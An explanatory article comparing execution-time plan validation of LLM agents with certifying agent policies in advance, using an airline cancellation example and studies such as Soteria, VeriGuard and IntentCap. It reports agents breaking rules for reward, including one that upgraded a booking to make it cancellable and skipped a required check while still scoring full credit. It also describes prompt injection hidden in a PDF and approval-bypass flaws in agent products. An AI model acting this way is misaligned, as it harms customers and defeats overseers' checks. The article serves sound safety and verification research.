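# Validating each plan of an LLM agent at execution time instead of certifying its policy in advance

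## Plans, agent policies and what it means to validate each

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around it carries them out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes the model's role as selecting and sequencing actions from a predefined set of tools to reach a goal. Organisations already run such agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, where a wrong action can be hard or impossible to undo.

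Developers who want an agent to meet certain requirements have two options. With certification in advance, they try to show, before anyone uses the agent, that its policy, or way of choosing actions, meets the requirements in all the situations they consider. With plan validation, they wait until the agent proposes a plan for a specific task and check that plan before its actions take effect.

The agent's actions are mostly tool calls. A tool is a function that the agent can invoke, and a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for instance "look up reservation, RES123". The tool returns a result, here the reservation's record. Some tools only read information, while others change something. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test suite for customer-service agents. Its simulated airline gives the agent six tools of each kind and a database of 500 users,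 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Sending the customer a message also counts as an action.

### Acting step by step and planning first

One of the most common designs, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), has no explicit plan. The model writes a thought about what to do next, makes one tool call, reads the result and starts again. An observer can see only the calls already made and perhaps the next one.

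In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner, usually a strong model, writes out all the steps, and an executor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary code, carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this design with ReAct, which adapts at once to a surprising result but tends towards short-term thinking. A plan made up front is predictable and can be inspected, but the executor will follow a flawed plan if the system has no way to replan. Many systems combine the two approaches, with a planner that sets the steps and a ReAct loop that handles each one, or a planner that revises the remaining steps after every result.

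Agents do not always follow their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan, then gave it to an ordinary ReAct executor without enforcing it. A rule-based checker tested whether each run followed the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across three models and four benchmarks, 12% to 68% of runs kept the order. For plans of more than ten steps, the share was always below a third. Checking a plan is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave, unless something also holds the executor to the plan or checks again during execution. A re-check is a further check of this kind, made after the plan or the relevant facts may have changed.

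### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes real trouble here, because two fields use it for different things.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that picks an agent's next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a function from each state to an action, with an LLM serving as that function. Because an agent rarely sees the full state of the world, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the policy over the history *h* of all observations, actions and rewards so far. Given *h*, the policy assigns a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each possible next action *a*.

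In a company, a policy is a document. The airline agent in τ²-bench works under several pages of instructions headed "Airline Agent Policy", which cover matters from baggage allowances to compensation. *PolicyBank* (2026), which deals with how agents interpret such documents, uses the word for the permissions that the written rules imply, meaning which actions the agent may and may not take. The symbol π is also ambiguous. It stands for the decision function in reinforcement learning, for the permissions in *PolicyBank*, and for a plan in the survey by Dantas and colleagues.

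From here on, *agent policy* means only the agent's decision rule. An organisation's written requirements are *rules*, and a rule written so that a program can check it is a *specification*. Certification in advance is a claim about an agent policy or a fixed workflow over all the histories that the developers consider, whereas plan validation is a claim about one plan for one task.

### When a plan satisfies a specification

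Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). Each action is drawn from the agent's tools and has its details filled in, as in "cancel RES123" rather than "cancel a reservation".

A bare sequence is often too rigid, because the right fourth step may depend on what the third one returns. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that writes plans as directed graphs. The nodes are stages of the procedure and the edges are transitions, most of them tool calls. Each edge has a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take that edge. Soteria allows no loops in these graphs, so each run is still a finite sequence.

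A run leaves a trace, which records each tool call with its arguments and result. Specifications are statements about traces. One example from He and colleagues states that every call that cancels a reservation *x* must come after a call that looked up the same *x*. Any finished trace either satisfies that specification or does not. A sequential plan satisfies it if the trace it produces does, and a branching plan satisfies it if every path through the graph does.

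Many researchers write such statements in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A typical formula is "always, if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access data". Since plans end, Dantas and colleagues use a variant of the logic for finite sequences.

Some requirements apply to a single tool call, regardless of what came before it. These belong in the tool's contract, which has a precondition and a postcondition. For example, a payment tool's precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and its postcondition might specify that the call returns a confirmation number. Contracts matter for checking a plan before it runs, because there are no results yet and the check has to rely on the postconditions.

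A plan can satisfy every specification without completing the customer's task, or complete the task while violating a specification. The safe success rate accounts for both problems by measuring the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, He and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, with the rules in its prompt but nothing to enforce them, completed 48% of tasks, but only 34% without a violation. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64%, and 52% without a violation.

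### Safety and liveness requirements

Since Leslie Lamport's work in the 1970s, computer scientists have divided specifications into two kinds according to what it takes to violate them. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that are now standard.

A safety requirement rules out some "bad thing". If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does later can repair it. For example, the airline's rules require the agent to obtain an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the booking database. If the agent breaks this requirement, the violation can be traced to a specific call. Safety in this technical sense does not depend on how serious the harm is, so it covers minor clerical rules as well as a ban on deleting patient records.

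A liveness requirement calls for some "good thing" to happen eventually. An unfinished run can always still satisfy it, because the good thing may yet happen. One of the specifications in He and colleagues' tests is of this type. It requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the contents. An agent that has just written the file has not yet violated this requirement.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Their definitions assume infinite runs and treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. An agent's task ends, so a liveness requirement, which says that something must eventually happen, has to be met by then. Soteria therefore tests safety requirements before each call and liveness requirements when the task is complete.

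The distinction matters in practice to anyone who relies on a step monitor, a program that checks each proposed tool call against the trace before the call runs. Such a monitor can prevent a safety violation by refusing the offending call. A liveness violation may involve no such call, because the fault is something the agent never does. He and colleagues make this point about NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA tool that they set up to have an LLM judge each call. It could block a write with no read before it, but it could not make the agent read the file afterwards. With a complete plan, however, one can see in advance whether the required step is there.

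An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety requirement, which is a good reason to count completed tasks as well as violations.

### Before, during and after execution

Dantas and colleagues sort checks by when they take place.

A check before execution examines the full plan, so the system can reject or revise it before anything irreversible happens, but this requires a complete plan. A check during execution examines each action just before it runs, or at most a few steps ahead. This suits agents that plan as they go, but it can't cover actions the agent has not yet generated. A check after execution examines the whole trace, including results. It is useful for audits and for improving the agent, but it can't prevent the harm it finds. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 check before execution, 8 during it and 6 after it; the other 9 have no defined time for the check. A system can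 also combine these checks, as Soteria does by checking the plan first and then each call.

However, "before execution" covers two different situations. A developer may check a fixed workflow months before the first customer appears, or a program may check a plan that the agent wrote a second ago in answer to a request. Most of the 15 studies require a workflow specified in advance, which puts them closer to certification than to plan validation. The two differ in whether the check happens before or after the agent receives the request and the facts that come with it.

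### The example: cancelling reservation RES123

A customer writes to an airline's agent: "Cancel my reservation RES123." He and colleagues use this request as their worked example, with two rules that they simplified from the τ²-bench airline:

- The customer must not have flown any flight on the reservation.
- The booking must be under 24 hours old.

The example leaves out parts of the full rules, which allow cancellation in more cases. In the version that Barres and colleagues give the agent, a customer can cancel if the booking is recent, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The agent must also ask for that reason, and must hand the case to a human if the customer has already flown any part of the trip.

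The agent has four tools for the job:

| Tool | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Get-Resv | Reservation number | Returns the record, including when the customer made the booking |
| No-Flown | Reservation number | Returns true if the customer has flown none of the flights |
| Hours-Diff | Two times | Returns the number of hours between them |
| Cancel-Resv | Reservation number and reason | Cancels the reservation |

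Only Cancel-Resv changes anything, and it works whether or not the rules allow the cancellation. The τ²-bench instructions warn the agent that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. An agent can therefore skip No-Flown, call Cancel-Resv and still satisfy the customer. In one test by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini received a request to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible, then cancelled both without checking whether any flights had been flown. The benchmark's scoring gave it full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome.

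When developers build this agent, they know the two rules and the four tools, but not whether RES123 meets the rules. RES123 may not even exist yet. The booking time is recorded only when the customer books, and the booking's age also depends on the time of the request. If the customer booked at 16:00 on 14 May, the booking is 23 hours old at 15:00 the next day, and the agent may cancel it provided the customer has not flown. If the request comes two hours later, the booking is 25 hours old and the agent must refuse. Whether the customer has flown can also change, because it depends on whether they have taken the first flight by then. Developers can program these checks in advance, but the agent gets the results from Get-Resv, No-Flown and Hours-Diff only after the customer has asked.

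## Why check the plan instead of certifying the agent policy

The main argument for validating plans is that it requires much less checking than certifying a policy. To certify the airline agent before deployment, its developers would have to show that it handles RES123 correctly whether the booking is 23 or 25 hours old, whether or not the customer has flown, and however the customer words the request. They would also have to show this for every other reservation and kind of request. A plan validator runs after the request has arrived, so it has only one plan to examine.

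### The two claims

Let *C* be the set of contexts the agent might meet. A context *c* covers whatever bears on the task, such as the customer's words, the state of the database and the permissions in force. Let *P*(*c*) be the set of plans that the agent policy might produce in *c*, and let *S*(*c*) be the specifications as they apply there. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Developers who certify the agent policy have to establish that

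for every *c* in *C* and every *p* in *P*(*c*): *p* ⊨ *S*(*c*).

In plan validation there is one actual context, *c*₀, and one proposed plan, *p*₀. The claim is

*p*₀ ⊨ *S*(*c*₀).

The claim about a single plan must still hold for every result that the tool contracts permit. For RES123, those results are a booking record, a number of hours and a true or false value from No-Flown. The checking program can examine the plan's behaviour in two cases, "24 or less" and "more than 24", instead of trying each number of hours.

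A proof of the certification claim would make individual checks unnecessary, since every plan would pass. But a thousand accepted plans don't prove that the next one will pass. An airline that relies on plan validation knows whether each plan it checks is acceptable, but not how often its agent will produce an acceptable one.

### Why the certification claim is out of reach

Certifying an agent's policy in advance is difficult partly because the agent can face so many contexts. If customers wrote only 50-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible messages, before counting the states of the database. Mathematicians can prove theorems about infinitely many cases, but they need something to reason from, such as the source code of an ordinary program. An LLM's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and there is no established way to derive from them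 a theorem such as "this agent never cancels a booking without checking for flown flights". Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks.

Certification is even harder because LLMs are random. An LLM normally samples each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution that gives nearly every token a tiny chance or more. Strictly speaking, *P*(*c*) then contains almost any possible plan, including terrible ones, so the certification claim is false. Developers can make the model always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness, but the inputs are still open-ended. They can also settle for the weaker claim that violations are rare.

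Another way around the problem is to assume that the model is reliable. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a method for verifying agent workflows in which each step has preconditions and postconditions. The verifier checks that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need. For steps that an LLM performs, the method explicitly assumes that the model can produce a result that meets the postconditions if the preconditions hold. This is useful for checking a workflow's design because it catches steps that depend on missing information. But it doesn't establish the model's reliability, which is what most people want a certificate for.

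The problem predates LLMs. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) considers agents written in formal logic, whose rules a verifier can read. She argues that even for these agents, certification before deployment is useful but insufficient if the agent revises its beliefs and goals while running, or if it works in an open system that other agents can join and leave. Some properties are difficult or impossible to check fully in advance, and repeating the full check each time the agent learns something may not help. She proposes adding run-time checks while keeping the advance ones, because each kind covers only the behaviours its designer thought to specify.

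### What testing can establish

Developers who accept the weaker claim can estimate the violation rate by testing. If the agent breaks a rule on a fraction *q* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent tests show no violations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After *n* tests without a violation, developers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *q* for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the violation rate of *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

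Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no one in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The 3 corresponds to 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

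| Violation rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

The τ²-bench airline suite has 50 tasks, so a perfect score would only show that the agent's violation rate is below about 6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 tests without a violation. If one test turns up a violation, they need about 47,000 tests for the same bound. If they change the agent in response, they must start counting again, because the earlier tests were run on a different agent.

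Getting enough independent test cases is a bigger obstacle than paying for the runs. At the per-task costs that He and colleagues report for airline agents without guardrails, 30,000 runs would cost roughly $930 with GPT-5.4-mini and $9,500 with Claude Opus 4.6. But running each of the 50 tasks 600 times would reveal a lot about the model's randomness on those tasks and very little about how it would handle a new one. A proper test needs thousands of different situations, drawn in the proportions in which real customers will bring them.

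Even then, the bound is an average over the tested mix of requests. The rule of three also works for subgroups, with the subgroup's own *n*. If 1% of the 30,000 test requests concern partly flown trips, only 300 tests cover those trips, and the bound for them is 1 in 100. An attacker can cause more failures than an unlucky customer by looking for requests on which the agent fails and sending only those.

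The bound also applies to only one version of the model, and versions can differ greatly. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning on tasks with written limits, such as a cap on requests to an external service. On nine of the twelve tasks in one test set, the original model broke no rule in 36 attempts. After training that rewarded only the work done, the model broke a rule in 32 of 36 attempts on the same tasks, even though the instructions still stated the limits.

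Shen's results also show the effect of the test distribution. A model trained in this way was tested on 24 new tasks under different permissions, with everything else about the tasks unchanged. It broke a rule for extra reward in none of 48 attempts with generous permissions, but in 38 of 48 with restrictive ones. A team that had tested only with generous permissions would have seen no violations and been badly misled about how the model behaves under restrictive ones.

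Certifying a policy also depends on noticing violations during testing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to agents. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, got full credit for a run in which it cancelled two bookings without checking whether any flights had already been flown. To count violations properly, testers need specifications and a program that compares traces with them, which together are much of what plan validation requires.

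### What still needs certifying in advance

Plan validation does not get rid of advance certification. It changes what developers have to certify. Someone still has to show that the checker is sound:

for every *c* and every *p*: if the checker accepts *p* in *c*, then *p* ⊨ *S*(*c*).

Like the claim about the agent policy, this claim covers every *c* and every *p*, but it concerns an ordinary program with readable source code and a fixed procedure. Its developers can inspect it, test it, prove things about it, and build it on tools that other people have used for years. Soteria, for example, passes its proofs to Dafny, an established program verifier.

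Even with a sound checker, the specifications have to capture the written rules, and the tools have to behave as their contracts specify. The specifications and tools are both much smaller than the agent. He and colleagues needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas for the three sets of tasks in their experiments. An LLM drafted the formulas and the researchers corrected them, going through the rules clause by clause to check that each enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This took a few hours per set.

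The formulas are also more stable than the agent. An airline that switches to a new model can no longer rely on its old test results, but it can keep its specifications until its rules or tools change. He and colleagues used the same formulas with four models, and none of the models broke a specification across 207 tasks while Soteria was running. The share of airline tasks completed varied by model, from 60% with GPT-5.4-mini to 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

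The absence of violations is weak evidence that the formulas match the airline's rules. Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, and the researchers counted violations with the same formulas, so a working monitor should produce a count of zero. While auditing their results, the researchers found that they had encoded some formulas wrongly and left others out, and a sound checker cannot catch these errors.

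Tool contracts can be wrong as well. While the plan runs, Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the task if the result does not match. Stopping is the right response because the earlier check of the plan relied on that postcondition.

### What advance methods can do

The strongest results for checking in advance come from workflows whose steps developers have already set. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that reads a workflow from code written for any of four common agent frameworks and turns it into a graph. The nodes are steps such as LLM calls, tool calls, branching points and human approvals. The program then looks for defects in the graph without running the agent.

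Agentproof gives the example of an agent that sorts email. The developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent messages still go out, but replies to normal-priority ones are never sent. A runtime monitor might not detect the error until a normal-priority message arrives. Agentproof reports the dead end before deployment, along with the path that leads to it.

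Agentproof can also test whether an agent could get around a human approval. It removes all the approval nodes from the graph and looks for a remaining path to a sensitive tool, which would let the agent reach that tool without approval. For rules about order, such as "a human must review every drafted email", it turns the rule into a small state machine and explores the graph and the machine together. With |*V*| nodes and |*Q*| machine states, there are at most |*V*| × |*Q*| combinations, so it can check them all quickly.

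Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human approval step, though some of those ten arguably didn't need one. The program found that one workflow lacked an email review, which ten random simulated runs had not revealed. Checking the graph's structure took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, while the 18 workflows had 5 to 12 nodes each.

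The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included defects, so the counts show that the program finds such defects but not how common they are in practice. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for fast detection of structural defects their lowest certainty rating because it comes from this one study.

Agentproof succeeds where certification of an agent policy fails because the developer has narrowed what must be checked from every plan the agent might produce to every path through a graph, which a program can search completely. But the graph contains only the kinds of steps and the names of the tools. Agentproof can therefore verify that No-Flown lies on every path to Cancel-Resv, but not that both calls concern the same reservation or that No-Flown returned true. It also doesn't check the content of the LLM's outputs, and if the graph changes during execution, someone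 has to verify it again.

An agent that writes a new plan for each request produces a new graph each time. A program could run Agentproof's checks on each graph, and the delay would be negligible, since the structural checks take 0.04 milliseconds on a 50-node graph. This would be a form of plan validation, and the same algorithms can often be used for both plan validation and advance certification.

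*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar et al., 2025) combines a proof made in advance with a check at run time. The user gives a security request in plain English, for instance that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. An LLM then writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, along with the function's preconditions and postconditions. (The researchers call this function a policy, but it is a filter on the agent's actions, not an agent policy.) The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates and runs tests, and uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the tests or the proof fail, the LLM revises the code and the system tries again. Once the agent is in use, the function checks each action before the agent takes it.

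Researchers tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a suite of attacks that includes malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average about half the time or more, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none succeeded on any of the four models. An LLM that judged each action from the same information also stopped every attack, but it interfered more with the agent's tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 40% of its tasks under the LLM judge and 63% under VeriGuard.

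It is not clear how much the formal proof contributed to this. The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time, and the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The proof gives assurance about inputs outside the tests, which a benchmark can't easily measure, but it covers only the function itself. Another LLM extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text, so a correct function can still receive wrong information. On a web-browsing benchmark with GPT-4o, the system caught 99% of forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

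VeriGuard therefore supports certifying a checker more than certifying an agent. Miculicich and colleagues proved properties of a short program that stands between the agent and its tools, not of the agent's own decisions. They say that a person still has to confirm that the conditions express what the user meant.

### An agent that adapts without a checker

Perhaps the best objection to plan validation is that a well-trained agent may not need it. If an agent policy can take new facts into account as they arrive, it matters less that developers do not know them in advance.

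Shen trained some models on reward for the work alone and others with a penalty as well, so that they lost one point if they broke any rule during the task. One model trained with the penalty had practiced only repairing software and certifying the repairs. Shen then gave it a billing task in which permissions changed. When the owner withdrew permission to use an external service, the model switched to local computation. When the owner issued a new permission, it used the service again. Later the owner changed the validation rule but not the code, and the model reran the validation so that its evidence would be current. It finished all the work without breaking a rule, although a run that broke the rules could have earned a higher reward.

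This shows that an agent policy fixed before deployment can respond to later changes. It is weaker evidence that the penalty helps, because the model trained without the penalty also completed the billing task without breaking any rules.

Larger tests do show a difference. In one set of tasks, the evidence and approvals needed for a release changed during the work. The model trained on the work alone finished safely in 34 of 64 attempts, and the model trained with the penalty did so in 57. In a harder set, the owner also withdrew and later restored permission to use an outside vendor, and the models finished safely in 29 and 36 of 64 attempts, respectively. Both models finished all the work every time, so no one could have told from the finished work that the model trained with the penalty still broke a rule in 28 of its 64 attempts at the harder set.

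These results are for a model with 4 billion parameters, and Shen expects stronger models to handle simple cases more reliably. Better training would be very valuable to an airline because the agent would waste less time on plans that get rejected. But to certify that the rate of violations has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the airline would still need to run 30,000 tests on each version of the model. Shen's training also depended on programs that inspected the record of each run for violations. Where such programs exist and can read the current permissions, an airline could also use them to check actions in deployment.

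### When to certify in advance

Advance certification is the better choice when the workflow is fixed. If a company handles every refund with the same eight steps, it gains little from having a model rewrite them for each customer. Developers can search all the paths once and fix any errors before deployment. They can also show that every path has an exit. Plan validation can't guarantee this, because an agent may keep proposing plans that the checker rejects.

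Certifying the policy in advance also suits tasks with tight latency limits, because a check made before deployment doesn't delay the task, while checking each plan or call always does. The delay hardly matters in a customer-service chat, but it could in a control system that acts many times a second.

The hardest cases are those with no time to intervene. Rejecting a plan helps only if the system can switch to something safer in time. In automated driving, for example, a car can't just stop wherever it is when a check rejects its trajectory, so engineers have to prepare and verify a fallback manoeuvre beforehand.

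A company can use different methods for different requests. The airline could put ordinary cancellations through a fixed workflow and let the agent plan for unusual requests. Soteria does something similar within a single plan. For standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, He et al. verified sub-plans once, and the agent combines them to suit each request. The checker then examines the combination, relying on each sub-plan's contract instead of rechecking its steps.

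## What becomes known only at execution time

When developers finish building an agent, they have chosen the model and its weights, listed the tools and written the rules. But much of the information that determines whether a plan is acceptable becomes available only later, some before the agent starts planning and some when it is partway through the plan.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define an agent's execution context at a given step as the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of the systems around it, the currently authenticated sources, and a map of which sources may access or influence which others. They argue that no one can judge an action without this context. For example, deleting a file is routine if the logged-in user asked for a clean-up, but a security breach if the instruction came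 from a web page.

A plan checker also needs the current rules and tools, and it matters when each fact becomes available. For the airline agent, late-arriving context falls into six kinds:

| Context | Example | When it becomes known | How it can spoil a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and purpose | The customer asks what cancelling RES123 would cost | Before planning | A plan that cancels RES123 does more than the customer asked |
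| State of the world | The booking is 23 hours old | When the agent looks, though it keeps changing | The booking passes 24 hours while the customer decides |
| Tool results | No-Flown returns false | Only after that step | The next call in the plan, Cancel-Resv, would now break a rule |
| Identity, permissions and rule version | The airline shortens the 24-hour limit to 12 | Usually before planning, but it can change at any time | The plan follows the old limit |
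| Actions already committed | The agent has paid the refund | After each step | Repeating the call pays the customer twice |
| New or changed tools and agents | A new version of Cancel-Resv also cancels linked hotel bookings | Often between planning and acting | The same call now does more than the checker approved |

### How each kind of context arrives

The user's request is usually the first thing to become known at execution time, and it determines much of what the agent should be allowed to do. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. An agent should use it if the user asks it to refund whoever paid them last week, but using it while summarising an inbox would be theft. A developer who writes one permanent rule for the tool has to either block the refunds or leave the inbox task open to theft. Sometimes the request only points to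 the real instructions. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, the agent knows only its first step until it has read the page.

Tool results fill in details that the request leaves open. In the refund example, the agent learns the recipient and the amount only when it reads the list of transactions, so nobody could have written those values into a rule beforehand.

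The state of the world is easy to overlook because in many tests nothing changes while the agent is thinking. *VendingBench*, for instance, advances its clock only when the agent acts. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, the environment changes independently of the agent. *ARE* (2025) describes the platform behind it, where events alter the simulated world during a task and, in some scenarios, other agents replace apps such as email and shopping. The airline agent faces a similar problem, because its information about the booking can go out of date while the customer decides whether to confirm.

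Permissions change too, and commercial products have mishandled this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code), all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval and the product went ahead anyway. For example, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy, and in another case it ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments.

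An agent's own actions also use up its permissions. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks for one GitHub issue (an entry in a software project's task tracker). The paper's system, IntentCap, issues a permission that expires on first use, so it accepts the first call and denies an identical second one.

How often an agent's tools change depends on the product. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of 13 coding agents, six of which fix all their tools at the start. At the other extreme, Codex CLI rebuilds its tool list before every call to the model, and the model can request wider access mid-session.

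### Branch or re-check

If the agent has a fact before it plans, and the fact can't change during the task, one check of the plan against that fact is enough. A fact that the agent learns later, or that can change during the task, needs a branch in the plan or another check.

A planner can use branches, such as the guarded ones in He et al., when it can list the possible outcomes in advance, as it can for No-Flown. The TODO list could contain anything, so the planner can't list its outcomes. For such cases, Tiffany et al. leave a gap in the rules and fill it once the agent has read the page.

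A branch is also not enough if the fact can change after the agent looks it up. If No-Flown returns true at 10:00 and the customer boards at 10:20, a plan that cancels at 10:30 follows the correct branch but still breaks the rule. The agent's system therefore needs to check the fact again shortly before the action. The system in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), for example, rejects a validated plan if resources or permissions have changed since validation.

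### Context that is wrong or out of date

A checker can reach the wrong result if the facts it receives are wrong. Agentless, one of the coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, has a mode in which the model calls an editing tool and always gets the reply "File is successfully edited", whatever it sent. This is deliberate, because the surrounding program collects the edits and applies them later, but a checker that took the reply as proof of an edit would be mistaken. Errors can also come from guessing a fact before looking it up. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' tests, an LLM wrote a check for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

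Stale context is harder to notice, because an agent can have the latest version of everything, including a plan that is out of date. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels the order. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, which now includes the cancellation, but it follows the plan and ships the order anyway.

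An ordinary freshness check compares the second agent's copy of the requirement with the owner's current version, and here it passes. But validating the plan requires comparing the version the planner used with the owner's current version, which is possible only if the plan carries a record of its inputs.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows with five agents each and changed one requirement after the planning stage. An agent that checked only for freshness acted on the outdated plan in all 30 runs. When the system compared *F* with *H* and allowed one new plan, the agents completed all 30 workflows correctly. Because the researchers introduced a change in every run, these results don't show how often plans become outdated in practice. The comparison also detects only changes to inputs that the application has recorded and declared relevant.

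Tool lists can go out of date as well. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a tool server can notify the agent's software when its list changes. In *TTL for List Results*, McCaffrey (2026) noted that many clients have trouble keeping open the connections these notifications need, and proposed that servers also attach a lifetime to each list. The standard now requires servers to do so. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the lifetime is only a hint, so a server may change its tools before it expires.

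### Context from an attacker

Some context comes from people who want the agent to misbehave. In Zheng and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named repository. One PDF contains a hidden instruction to create the issue in the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools won't prevent this, because the task requires creating an issue. The agent can also choose the wrong repository by accident if it mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

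The agent can't simply ignore the PDF, which is the right source for the figures in the spreadsheets. It just has no business choosing the repository. IntentCap therefore assigns each part of a decision to one of four sources:

- The user supplies the goal, the files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure.
- Tool definitions set out what the agent can call.
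- The runtime environment, which includes tool results and documents, supplies observed values.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. They have not yet measured how well the system resists live attackers who adapt to it.

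Trusting more context also creates risks. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have an LLM write the rules for each request, using only context that the developer has marked as trusted. If that includes the address book, the LLM can limit emails to the user's own team instead of everyone at the company. But an email address can be long enough to hide malicious instructions, so each source that developers add improves the rules but also gives attackers another place to put instructions. Tiffany and colleagues let a tool result serve as data in a fixed check, but not change the check itself. The TODO list is an exception because the user chose to let that page supply the instructions, so anyone who can edit the page can give the agent tasks.

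Even facts that are true, current and from the right source can mislead in combination. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket. Someone approves a change to version 7. The ticket is then updated to version 8, and a change to that version is approved, but the approval is later withdrawn. A checker that tests separately whether a live approval exists and whether version 8 is current will find that both are true, although the live approval is for version 7. The checker has to confirm that the approval applies to the current version.

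### Whether agents look before they act

If agents reliably looked up the facts before acting, a separate checker would have less to do. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. It uses 50 tasks written in plain language, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages, assigning web traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. Ten of them have no solution. Each task has a hidden model in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, that defines when each action is possible and what it changes, so a program can check every action exactly.

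In the offline setting, a model reads the full description and returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the online setting, an agent uses some tools to inspect the state and others to change it. If the agent takes an action whose precondition does not hold, the attempt ends, since such an action might be unsafe in a real system. The agent's instructions include a warning about this and advice to query the state when unsure. Four models made 1,200 offline attempts with six prompting methods and 600 online attempts in three agent designs.

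The best offline combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks, and the best online combination solved 40%. An average online attempt contained 5.8 actions but only 0.5 queries of the state, and the agent checked the state between one action and the next in just 7.3% of cases. Violated preconditions accounted for 84% of failed online attempts at solvable tasks.

The online setting was not inherently harder, because an agent could have collected the whole description with four queries, planned as an offline model would, and carried out the plan. A lack of queries can't fully explain the gap either, because offline models can't query anything and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, which is an argument for planning first.

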